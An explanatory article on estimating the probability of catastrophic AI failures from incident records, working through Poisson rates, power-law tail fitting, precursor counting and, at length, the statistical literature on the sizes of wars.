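# Can AI incident records support estimates of the probability of catastrophic failures?

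## What an estimate of a rare catastrophe requires

An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Several organisations keep public lists of such events, mostly drawn from press reports. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, though that total includes "hazards", which have not yet harmed anyone. Some entries describe deadly events, including an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. No entry describes an AI failure that killed anywhere near a million people.

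Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, roughly a large-scale harm that could stem from their most capable models. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, and the Code lists incident databases among the possible sources of information. But catastrophic AI risk has little precedent, so there are few past cases to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts disagree about how the scenarios would unfold and what numbers to assign to them.

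A catastrophe here means an event far more severe than those on record, and estimating its probability requires a threshold for how severe it must be. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, set a threshold of death or serious injury for 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns far larger events. An event that meets the lower threshold can be thousands of times more likely than one that meets the higher threshold.

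### Frequency and severity

The probability of a catastrophe depends on how often harmful events occur and how large they are. The simplest model of frequency is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Raindrops landing on a paving stone in steady rain behave roughly like this, and a long gap does not make the next drop any more likely to come soon. Under this model, clusters and lulls occur by chance. The model has one parameter, the rate λ (lambda), in events per year.

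Severity is the size of an event's harm. For an AI incident, it might be measured in deaths, money or the number of victims. Extrapolating beyond the worst recorded case requires a quantity like these. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). These ratings help with sorting, but a 5 is not five times as severe as a 1, so the ratings have to be converted back into deaths or dollars before they can be used for extrapolation.

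Even deciding what counts as one event is hard. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs or affects many people counts as one incident or many. In Atherton's list, Discord's reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users is one incident, while two Florida scams that used AI-made pictures of missing dogs are two. Counting several small events as one large one lowers λ and raises the severities. Attributing harm to a system is also hard. Another entry concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, and no one knows how many of the deaths resulted from that failure.

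### Power laws

Unlike city populations, adult heights cluster around a typical value, and even the most extreme are within about a factor of two of it. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that the average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, which is almost no help in estimating the population of New York. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applies this kind of distribution to heights, imagining that they follow a power law but keep their real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

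A power law is a distribution in which the density of events of size x (how thickly events are packed around that size) falls as x^−α above some minimum size, x_min. The number α is the density exponent. An estimate of catastrophe needs something slightly different, the chance that an event is *at least* as large as x. Adding up the density from x upwards gives

P(size ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

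so the exponent drops by one. This smaller number, α − 1, is the tail exponent, and it governs how fast large events thin out: a tenfold larger size is 10^(α − 1) times rarer. If α were 2 for towns, a country with 100 towns above 10,000 people would have about ten above 100,000 and one above a million. If α were 2.5, there would be about three above 100,000, and most likely none above a million.

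Clauset and colleagues give 2 to 3 as the usual range for α, with exceptions. At 2 or below, the mean of the distribution is infinite, so the average severity in the record never settles, because every so often a new largest event raises it. Real harms are bounded, but a power law for deaths assigns a small positive probability even to an event that kills more people than are alive. The power law must therefore stop holding at some size, and that size cannot be determined from data on smaller events.

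### From rates to probabilities

Multiplying the frequency of events by the chance that each is large enough gives the yearly rate of events of at least size x:

rate(x) = λ (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

In this formula λ counts only the events of at least size x_min. The return period is one divided by this rate, the average time between events of at least that size. The familiar case is the 100-year flood, a water level that a river reaches or exceeds once a century on average. It does not keep to a timetable. Under a Poisson process the chance of seeing no event at all in T years is exp(−rate × T), so the chance of at least one is

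1 − exp(−rate × T)

A 100-year flood has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century and about a 26% chance during a 30-year mortgage. In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson described wars by combining Poisson arrivals with power-law sizes, and Clauset tests the same combination with modern statistics.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ten events a year kill at least 10 people each (λ = 10 and x_min = 10), and we want to know how often an event kills at least a million, which is 100,000 times the minimum. With α = 2, the yearly rate is 10 × 100,000^−1, or 0.0001, which is one event in 10,000 years. With α = 1.7, it is 10 × 100,000^−0.7, or about 0.00316, which is one event in about 316 years. The chance of at least one such event over the next century is about 1% with α = 2 and 27% with α = 1.7.

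| Deaths, at least | Return period if α = 2 | Return period if α = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | 100 years | 13 years |
| 100,000 | 1,000 years | 63 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 years | 316 years |

The ratio between the two columns is two in the first row and doubles with each row after that. The central difficulty of extrapolation is that errors in α compound in this way. If an analyst gets λ wrong by a factor of two, every return period is wrong by a factor of two. An error of 0.3 in α doubles the error in the return period with each tenfold step beyond the threshold, so after five steps the estimate is wrong by a factor of 32. Analysts have to estimate α from the events on record, nearly all of which lie in the upper rows of such a table.

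### Counting near-accidents

Another method estimates the probability from precursors instead of a severity distribution. Precursors are events that complete part of a path to an accident and would have become accidents if other things had also failed. Aviation has long distinguished such events from accidents. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns them. The term "AI incident" covers both. The method also needs a measure of exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. Someone who drives 15,000 miles a year has more chances to crash than a neighbour who drives 500, however carefully they both drive.

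The analyst gives each precursor a conditional accident probability, the chance that it would have become the accident, then adds these up and divides the sum by the exposure over which the precursors occurred. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that airlines record 40 cockpit fires in 10 million flights, none of which causes a crash, and that engineers give each fire a 1 in 200 chance of having brought the aircraft down. The probabilities add up to 0.2 accidents in 10 million flights, or one crash from this cause per 50 million flights. The method can thus estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, but someone has to supply the 1 in 200. Engineers often get such figures from a fault tree, a diagram that joins component failures through AND and OR gates to show which combinations lead to disaster. Without a reasonable model of how the precursor could lead to the accident,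 the conditional probabilities, and therefore the final estimate, are guesses.

### What the record has to be like

Extrapolation assumes that the same process would produce the catastrophe and the smaller events. A hospital's log of slips on wet floors can't be used to estimate the chance that the roof falls in, though both injure patients, and a power law fitted to the slips would still give a probability for an accident with a thousand casualties. Precursor counting has a similar weakness, because its total leaves out any accident whose early stages nobody has observed.

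Both methods also need a complete record, or one that misses a known share of events. For extrapolation, completeness matters only above x_min, since the analyst discards everything smaller. If reporters miss half the events of every size, the estimate of λ is half its true value and α is unaffected. If they miss more of the small events than of the large ones, α is also wrong, and the table above shows the effect. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) warns that the AI Incident Database favours highly visible events. Atherton cautions against reading clusters in it as frequencies. It has a run of entries from Kosovo because he searched the local press there and worked backwards.

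Near-misses are even harder to collect in full, because little or nothing happened. Aviation has a mature system for collecting them, NASA's confidential and voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a record of failures by AI agents, cites NASA's statement that these reports cannot show how often events occur in total or establish a stable trend. Voluntary reports can teach engineers a great deal about causes even when they cannot serve as the numerator in an estimate of frequency. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

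An estimate also needs a denominator, such as passenger miles in aviation. The AI Incident Database page reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of deaths alone would mix the safety of flying with the growth of air travel. Precursor counting cannot produce a rate without a similar measure of activity. Extrapolation can use calendar years instead, but only while the amount of activity stays constant. For AI, the natural units might be miles driven, conversations held or tasks that agents carry out, and the companies that run the systems hold most of those counts. *Quantifying Automation Risk* therefore recommends getting audit data from them rather than relying on public databases alone.

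The last requirement is that the process be stationary, meaning that its event rate and size distribution do not change over time, as with a die thrown once a minute. Traffic accidents in a town that doubles in population are not stationary, and recorded AI incidents do not appear to be either. Booth (2026), a reporter for TIME, found that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024.

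Growth on that scale greatly changes the estimate. In the invented example with α = 1.7, the chance of an event that kills a million people is about 3% over ten years if the rate is constant. If the rate grows by half every year, the same formula, with the sum of the yearly rates in place of rate × T, gives about 30%. Booth's figures don't show which calculation fits AI, because they count reports, which can increase because AI is more widely used or the press pays closer attention, as well as because systems are more dangerous. Small incidents might also become more common without changing the rate of very large ones, if α has risen at the same time.

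## Fitting a heavy tail and extrapolating beyond the data

For most of the past century, researchers estimated α by fitting a straight line to a log-log plot, whose axes go up in powers of ten. The density x^−α is a line with slope −α on such a plot, so they plotted how often each size occurred and measured the slope. Vilfredo Pareto did this for wealth at the end of the 19th century, and Richardson later did it for wars.

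A straight line is weak evidence of a power law, because samples from different distributions look almost as straight. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal (the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight. The exponential has a thin tail, meaning that events many times the average size practically never happen. The slope can also be badly wrong. A line fitted to a histogram of 10,000 values with a true α of 2.5 gave an estimate of 1.39, with a stated error of only 0.05.

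### The standard procedure

Clauset and colleagues proposed a replacement that analysts still use, for instance on cyber-insurance risks in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026). The analyst first fits a power law to the events above each candidate threshold and sets x_min to the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap, at any size, between the share of those events up to that size and the share that the fitted curve predicts. The gap is large when the threshold is too low, because the fit includes events that don't follow the power law. It is also large when the threshold is too high, because few events remain and chance has more effect.

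The estimate of α comes from maximum likelihood, which selects the value that would have made the recorded events most probable. For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ, all at or above x_min, the formula is

α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

Suppose that x_min is 10 and that five accidents killed 12, 15, 20, 40 and 100 people. If each death toll is divided by x_min, the natural logarithms of the results add up to 4.97, so α is 1 + 5/4.97, or about 2.0. If the worst accident had killed 1,000 people instead of 100, α would be about 1.7. Five events are too few for a reliable estimate, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50.

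These two steps will fit a power law to any data, including adult heights, so the next step tests the fit. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above x_min, repeats the whole fit on each, and counts how often an artificial set lies further from its own fitted curve than the real data lie from theirs. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. Passing the test means little when the record is short, because in their simulations lognormal and exponential samples of 100 values or fewer usually passed too. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, note that the test also sometimes rejects data simulated from a true power law.

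Finally, the analyst fits rival distributions to the same events, compares their likelihoods, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The usual rivals are the lognormal and a power law with a cutoff, which follows a power law at first and then falls exponentially. Clauset and colleagues ran this procedure on 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the simulation test, but only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, was a convincing power law after comparison with the rivals. A lognormal fitted the deaths in wars and in terrorist attacks about as well as a power law did.

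### The error in the exponent

Even if the procedure works, a short record leaves a large sampling error in α. The standard error is approximately (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of events above x_min. With 50 such events and an estimate of α = 2, the standard error is about 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 1.72 to 2.28.

The best estimate of the share of events above x_min that are at least 1,000 times x_min is 1,000^−1, or 0.001. At the two ends of the range for α, the share is about 0.007 and 0.00015, which differ by a factor of 46. If ten events a year exceed x_min, the best estimate of the return period for events this large is 100 years, but the data are compatible with anything from about 15 to 680 years.

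The range narrows slowly as the number of events grows. With 200 events the factor is still about 7, and reducing it to 2 takes about 1,500 events. These figures assume that the tail follows a power law exactly and that the analyst knows where it starts.

### Choosing the threshold

In practice the analyst doesn't know x_min, and the interval above ignores the error in choosing it. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, tested the minimum distance procedure for choosing x_min on data that followed a power law from the smallest value up, so the best choice was to keep every event. About a quarter of the time, the procedure discarded more than a quarter of the events. The typical error in the exponent was a third larger than it needed to be, and intervals that should have missed the true value 5% of the time missed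 it more than 8% of the time. Their corrected interval extends 2.74 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In the example with 50 events, that increases the factor from 46 to about 210.

Setting the threshold too high mainly makes the estimate of α noisier. Setting it too low biases the estimate in a direction that depends on the smaller events. In many records, the frequency of smaller events falls more slowly with size than that of large events, so including them makes the estimate of α too low and the estimated probability of catastrophe too high. *Powerlaw* (2013), a paper on software for these fits, notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive to mismatches at the far end of the tail, so it offers little protection against this bias.

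Other methods of choosing a threshold can give very different estimates. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 and found none entirely satisfactory. They applied most of them to 139 summers of daily rainfall in Padua to estimate the 100-year level, the daily total that one year in a hundred exceeds on average. Although the record was longer than 100 years, the estimates ran from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest is plainly wrong, since more than 50 days in the record were about that wet or wetter. Methods that fitted a more flexible distribution, mostly by maximum likelihood, gave a much narrower range of 108 to 125 millimetres, while the procedure of Clauset and colleagues gave 146. Belzile and Davison add that the transition to the tail is usually gradual, so there is no "correct threshold".

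The bootstrap is a partial remedy. The analyst draws a new record of the same length at random from the old one, with repeats, re-estimates x_min and α, and repeats this thousands of times. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) used this method to estimate the chance of at least one attack, anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007, as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001. The paper counts 2,749 deaths in that attack. With x_min fixed at 10 deaths, the estimate was 30%, with a 90% interval of 20% to 41%. Letting x_min vary raised the estimate to 35% and widened the interval to 18% to 67%. When an estimate depends this much on x_min, the analyst should at least show the result for several values. One finding about AI models, discussed below, reverses when x_min changes.

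### Rival distributions

Two distributions can be indistinguishable within the record but imply very different probabilities for events larger than any in it. For example, Clauset and colleagues used a lognormal in their demonstration, and the power law that best fits its values above their threshold of 15 has an α of about 2.03. The table compares the share of events above a given size under each distribution.

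| Size, as a multiple of x_min | Power law | Lognormal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.88% | 0.20% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.083% | 0.0014% | 59 |

In a record of 100 events, the power law predicts about nine events larger than 10 times the threshold, and the lognormal predicts about eight. That difference is too small to show which distribution is correct. But an analyst who wrongly assumed a power law would overstate the chance of the largest events by a factor of 59, and one who wrongly assumed a lognormal could understate it by a similar factor.

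Longer records make it easier to tell a power law from a lognormal, but they may need to be very long. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2012) found in simulations that the comparison needed about 20,000 values to reliably favour a true power law over a lognormal. The OECD's AI monitor has about that many entries of every kind. Only about 200 values were needed to show that lognormal data did not follow a power law.

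Clauset and Woodard report the estimate from every distribution that passes the tests. For an attack on the scale of 11 September, the lognormal gave a probability of 11%, the also heavy-tailed stretched exponential gave 19%, and the power law with the same threshold gave 30%. They chose not to average these figures because an average can hide the disagreement. A known mechanism would be a better guide to choosing a tail than any statistical test. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on the paper, they argue that without one there is little theoretical reason to prefer one tail to another.

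### Upper limits and coarse severities

A pure power law overstates the chance of events near or beyond a physical limit, such as the one on hurricane winds. Virkar and Clauset explain that the size of atmospheric convection cells and the rate at which the ocean supplies energy limit how strong a storm can get. They found that a power law with a cutoff fit the whole range of recorded storms better than a pure one. If no recorded event comes close to the limit, the limit has to come from outside the data, as in Cirillo and Taleb's method for wars, which sets a maximum number of deaths.

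The limit's effect depends on the threshold for catastrophe. If α is 2, capping deaths at eight billion lowers the estimated chance that an event kills at least a million people by about one part in 8,000. The cap has a much larger effect on an estimate of average deaths.

Severity data are also often crude. Journalists and officials favour round numbers, and Clauset and Woodard found unusually many attacks with exactly 10, 20, 100 or 200 deaths in one terrorism database. The power law failed the simulation test on that database, perhaps only because of the rounding. Broad severity categories are a bigger problem. If the analyst in the earlier example knew only which power-of-ten range each of the 50 events fell into, the standard error would rise from 0.14 to 0.17 under Virkar and Clauset's formula, and the factor of 46 would become about 110.

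Wide categories also hide bends in the tail. Clauset and colleagues used exact measurements of Californian earthquakes, and they rejected the pure power law and strongly favoured one with a cutoff. Virkar and Clauset grouped the same earthquakes by powers of ten and did not reject the pure power law. Someone with only the grouped data would probably have missed the cutoff and overestimated the largest earthquakes.

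The remedy is to treat each severity as a range and calculate the probability that an event falls inside it. Belzile and Davison also recommend this for rounded measurements. Even if someone converted the MIT tracker's 1-to-5 ratings into such ranges, a fit above level 3 would use only two or three categories.

### Mixed and changing processes

When a record mixes several kinds of event, the kind with the heaviest tail produces nearly all the very largest events, even if it is a small minority. A single fit mostly reflects the majority, so it tends to understate the risk. Suppose that, above the same threshold, 90 events follow a power law with α = 3 and 10 follow one with α = 1.7. A single power law fitted to all 100 has an α of about 2.7 and understates the expected number of events at least 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of about 90.

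The terrorism data showed a similar effect on a smaller scale. International attacks made up 12% of the record and had an α of 1.9, against 2.4 for all attacks. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the estimated probability of an attack on the scale of 11 September rose from 35% to 56%. Separating the types is the natural remedy, but it requires knowing which distinctions matter. It also leaves less data for each type, and the 90% interval ran from 34% to 84%. AI incident records mix scams, car crashes and military strikes, and analysts could divide them by type of system, harm or cause, with a different α for each division.

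A record can also mix periods with different risks. Clauset and Woodard found that x_min clustered at two values in their resampled records. They suspected a mixture of event types, while a published *Discussion* of their paper (2014) suggests that the record combines two or more eras of terrorism. A fit to the whole record overstates future risk if prevention reduces large events faster than small ones, and understates it if the means of causing great harm are spreading.

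Analysts can look for drift in the size distribution by checking whether the share of large events stays constant. Deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at around 8%. Because the size distribution showed no clear change, Clauset and Woodard could keep it fixed in their forecasts while varying the rate of attacks. Where the share does change, Belzile and Davison describe fitting each period separately or letting the threshold vary with time. Both methods assume that reporters' coverage of small and large events has not changed.

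### Averages that never settle

Insurers and regulators often want the average harm per event, which is infinite under a pure power law with an α of 2 or less. With α = 1.7, events ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes twice as much to total harm as the step before. A record 100 times as long will typically have an average about seven times as high.

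An average from a short record is usually too low, because the event that would raise it has not happened yet. This happens even when α is slightly above 2 and the true mean exists. For example, in the power law behind the "80/20" rule, 92% of observations fall below the true mean, according to Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) argues that models with an infinite average often fit observed losses better than models with a finite one, even though real losses are finite. It cites studies of nuclear accidents and cyber losses whose exponents correspond to an α of 1.6 to 1.7. An analyst can make the average finite by capping the largest loss, but with α = 1.7, a cap ten times as high doubles the average. The estimate therefore depends largely on the assumed worst possible loss, about which the record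 contains the least information.

It is safer to estimate the chance that an event exceeds a stated size, which is finite for any α above 1. Taleb notes in *Doing Statistics Under Fat Tails* that maximum likelihood still works for estimating α. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of events over methods based on averages or variances.

### The case for fitting anyway

Despite these many sources of error, Clauset and Woodard defend fitting a tail because people need some estimate of the probability of rare events, and thin-tailed models can severely underestimate that probability. Their example is financial models that assigned a negligible probability to widespread defaults on subprime loans.

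In Clauset and Woodard's terrorism data, a power law with α = 2.4 and a minimum of 10 deaths has an average of 35 deaths and gives each attack about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The record contains almost 1,000 attacks above that minimum, so one that large is not very surprising. An exponential distribution with the same minimum and average gives each attack a chance of less than 1 in 10^47. The heavy-tailed models that Clauset and Woodard compared differed only by a factor of about three in their estimates of the probability of an attack that large over the whole period.

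They also tested the method on simulated data. With samples as small as 40 events, the error in the estimated probability was fairly small on average, and with 100 or more events, the estimates averaged within a few percent of the true value. The conditions were favourable because the simulated data followed a power law and the target was the largest value in each sample, rather than one 1,000 times larger.

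A fitted tail can also improve on the intuition that the worst event so far is about as bad as things get. The attack on New York killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest in the database. Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law only to attacks from before 1998, nearly all of them international, and estimated a 48% chance of at least one attack on that scale over the 40 years, with a wide interval of 31% to 61%. This is a single case, and they chose it because the attack had already happened.

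## Estimating the largest wars from the record of wars

Researchers have extrapolated from the sizes of wars for longer than from almost any other kind of disaster. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on what he called "deadly quarrels", from murders to world wars. Based on the wars between states from 1820 to 1945, he claimed that wars begin as a Poisson process and that their death tolls follow a power law, which together describe a stationary process.

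Clauset tested both claims on the Correlates of War data, the list that most researchers use. It covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and measures severity in battle deaths, which exclude civilians. The smallest wars killed 1,000 people, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907. The fitting procedure set x_min at 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars, and gave an α of 1.53 with a standard error of 0.07. The power law passed the simulation test with a p-value of 0.78, and the Poisson process passed with 0.13, both above the usual cut-off of 0.10. On average, a new war began every 1.91 years.

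With an α of 1.53, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset puts the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43% per century. Putting his best estimates into the formula for return periods gives 37%. His own figure is higher because it averages over many fits to resampled records, and the fits with a low α raise the average more than those with a high α lower it.

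### How long a peace has to last

No war since 1945 has come near that size. The historian John Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986, and scholars have argued ever since about whether it reflects a real change. Clauset checked how often a stationary process would produce such a peace by chance. He kept the starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the record, and repeated this many times.

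He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. Yet 62% of the simulated histories had a stretch of 64 years or more with no more than five large wars. A cluster as violent as that of 1914 to 1939 appeared in 11% of them.

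Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that large wars continue to occur once every 12.8 years. It would take about another 100 years for the peace to become statistically distinguishable from luck. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller got a similar answer from simpler reasoning. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he said that there had been one or two "really really big wars" per century on average, and that the world would need another 70 to 75 years without one, which would make about 150 years in all. At two such wars per century, the chance of none in 150 years is exp(−3), or 5%, the conventional level for statistical significance.

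These results don't show that the risk has stayed the same. Suppose 20 wars since 1945 exceed the fitting threshold and their true α has risen to 1.7. The standard error would be about 0.16, so an estimate close to the old value of 1.53 would not be surprising. Yet wars 1,000 times the threshold would have become about three times rarer. Clauset accepts that the rules could have changed, though not dramatically. He finds the apparent stability mysterious, given how much populations, trade and weapons have changed since 1823. He suggests that peace in Europe may have happened to coincide with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

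### Two thousand years of wars

A longer record would help, but old death tolls are unreliable. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Some of these estimates are based on a fall in the tax census count, but the count may have fallen only because fewer officials were left to carry it out.

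Cirillo and Taleb treated each death toll as a range. They repeatedly drew a random value between the lowest and highest estimates for every conflict and refitted the tail, and the exponent barely changed. They also removed conflicts at random, and report that their results would hold even if a third of the data were missing. This is not very surprising, because the exponent depends on the logarithms of the tolls, and errors that affect large and small wars alike mostly cancel out. The tests assume that the true tolls lie within the historians' ranges and that the wars missing from the record resemble those in it.

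The way historians group conflicts is harder to correct for. They count a century of campaigns as one event, "the Mongol invasions", which makes past wars look fewer and larger. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any event longer than 25 years, but found no reason to prefer 25 years to 17.

Cirillo and Taleb also had to decide whether to adjust death tolls for population. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, and the An Lushan rebellion killed about 13 million. If each toll is scaled up to the world population of 2015, the rebellion becomes the deadlier of the two, with about 390 million deaths compared with about 230 million for the war. Cirillo and Taleb fitted both versions and found similar tails, with an α of about 1.67 for the raw figures and 1.63 for the scaled ones.

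### A tail that stops at the world's population

With α below 2, the fitted power law has an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale of deaths. If L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population, a toll of y becomes

φ(y) = L − H ln[(H − y) / (H − L)]

This hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. But 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, 7.1 billion become about 31 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. The stretched tolls have no upper limit, so one can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to them and then convert the result back to real deaths. The converted distribution gives no probability to tolls above H.

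It also has a finite average, which Cirillo and Taleb call the "shadow mean" and which allows for wars larger than any so far. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the population of 2015, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.9 times the recorded average. The exact population doesn't matter much, since raising H to 9 billion only increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

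With their exponent, limiting deaths to the world's population lowers the chance that a war kills at least a billion people by only about 5%, compared with a power law that has no limit. For a war that kills 99% of humanity, it lowers the chance by about 60%. So the limit alone does not make such a war astronomically unlikely. For that, the tail would have to start thinning out faster than a power law well before the limit.

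Cirillo and Taleb reach much the same conclusion as Clauset about the long peace. In their unscaled data, conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. Under a Poisson process with that average, a gap of at least 60 years has about a 52% chance. They conclude that the data favour neither a structural change nor its absence.

### The case that war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, is the best-known advocate of a decline in war. He accepts that the sizes of wars have a heavy tail. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes him as writing that a war with 100 million deaths is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". His case rests largely on deaths as a share of population, which have fallen steeply since 1945.

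Dividing war deaths by world population gives the right measure of the chance that a randomly chosen person dies in a war, but using that measure to study the process that makes wars grow requires a further assumption. Clauset points out that it treats a doubling of Canada's population as if it would make a war in Yemen more violent. World population has also grown so fast that dividing by it produces a decline in almost any record of wars, even if the wars haven't changed.

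Some statistical tests do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed for heavy tails to look for dates when the distribution shifted. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. Clauset had compared the years before and after the start of the Second World War, so the later, supposedly peaceful period included the Korean War, one of the deadliest on the list.

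Gaps in the list of wars may also hide a decline. Spagat and colleagues object that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars leaves out 19th-century wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They instead used Project Mars, a data set of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars became much less frequent after 1950. The evidence for a decline remained strong when they kept only the larger wars, and became stronger when they divided deaths by population. They suggest that the decline began then because the United States and the Soviet Union learned from the Korean War, which came close to going nuclear, to keep their wars limited.

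This is better evidence of a change than the earlier tests could provide, but it covers only soldiers killed in battle in conventional wars. Project Mars records about 100,000 such deaths for the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China, while historians put the total, including deaths from famine and disease, in the tens of millions. The two measures would give very different estimates of the chance that a war kills ten million people.

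### Starting a war and letting it grow

Halving the number of wars only halves the number of catastrophic ones, unless the distribution of sizes also changes. Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) therefore treats the start of wars and their escalation as separate questions. He measured how readily countries fight by how often pairs that could plausibly go to war used force against each other. By that measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the World Wars. On escalation, he found no sign that the power law for the sizes of wars had changed after 1945.

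He also thought that the largest wars need no special explanation. He told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that they are "a lot more ordinary than we would think" and come from a series of decisions by people who don't want to stop fighting. If so, the small wars in the record are informative about the large ones, as extrapolation requires.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues tested this idea in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) by following battle deaths from year to year in the wars of 1946 to 2008. Large wars usually became large because the fighting intensified, not because they started large or lasted a long time. In each further year of war, the yearly death toll had about a 10% chance of doubling and about a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Falls of the same size were about as likely. Civil wars tended to calm down once they had become very deadly, but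 wars between states did not.

They then simulated wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly changes. For wars between states, the simulations produced enough large wars only if the fighting could escalate, so escalation could explain the heavy tail. But the evidence on wars between states is limited to 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars, so they used the pattern of changes from civil wars, made the first year 20 times as deadly, and let the fighting change twice as fast. Other adjustments also reproduced the record. And because no war in the record is larger than the Second World War, there is no data on whether escalation slows down beyond that size.

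### The chance of a war that kills everyone

If escalation doesn't slow down, the tail of the distribution can be extrapolated to wars of any size. Nautilus reports Clauset's estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in the Second World War. The median is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years and a 95% chance within 11,000. Braumoeller's fitted tail gives any new war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight billion battle deaths, roughly the world's population.

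Clauset's exponent and threshold give almost the same figure, 3.3 in 10,000. Raising α by two standard errors reduces that to 0.5 in 10,000, and lowering it by the same amount increases it to 23 in 10,000. This roughly 50-fold range assumes that the power law holds. Stephen Clare, who has written on the risk of war between great powers, started from Braumoeller's figure, allowed for the possibility that war has become less likely, and estimated a 0.95% chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099, or about one such war in 8,000 years.

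Vasco Grilo, whose online essays fit tails to several kinds of disaster, objected to both the variable and the tail. He took battle deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, and assumed that as many civilians died as soldiers. He then fitted all 111 distributions in a software library to the deadliest tenth of the years, about 20 of them. Among the 100 that fitted best, the median estimate of the annual chance of extinction was about 6 in 100 trillion.

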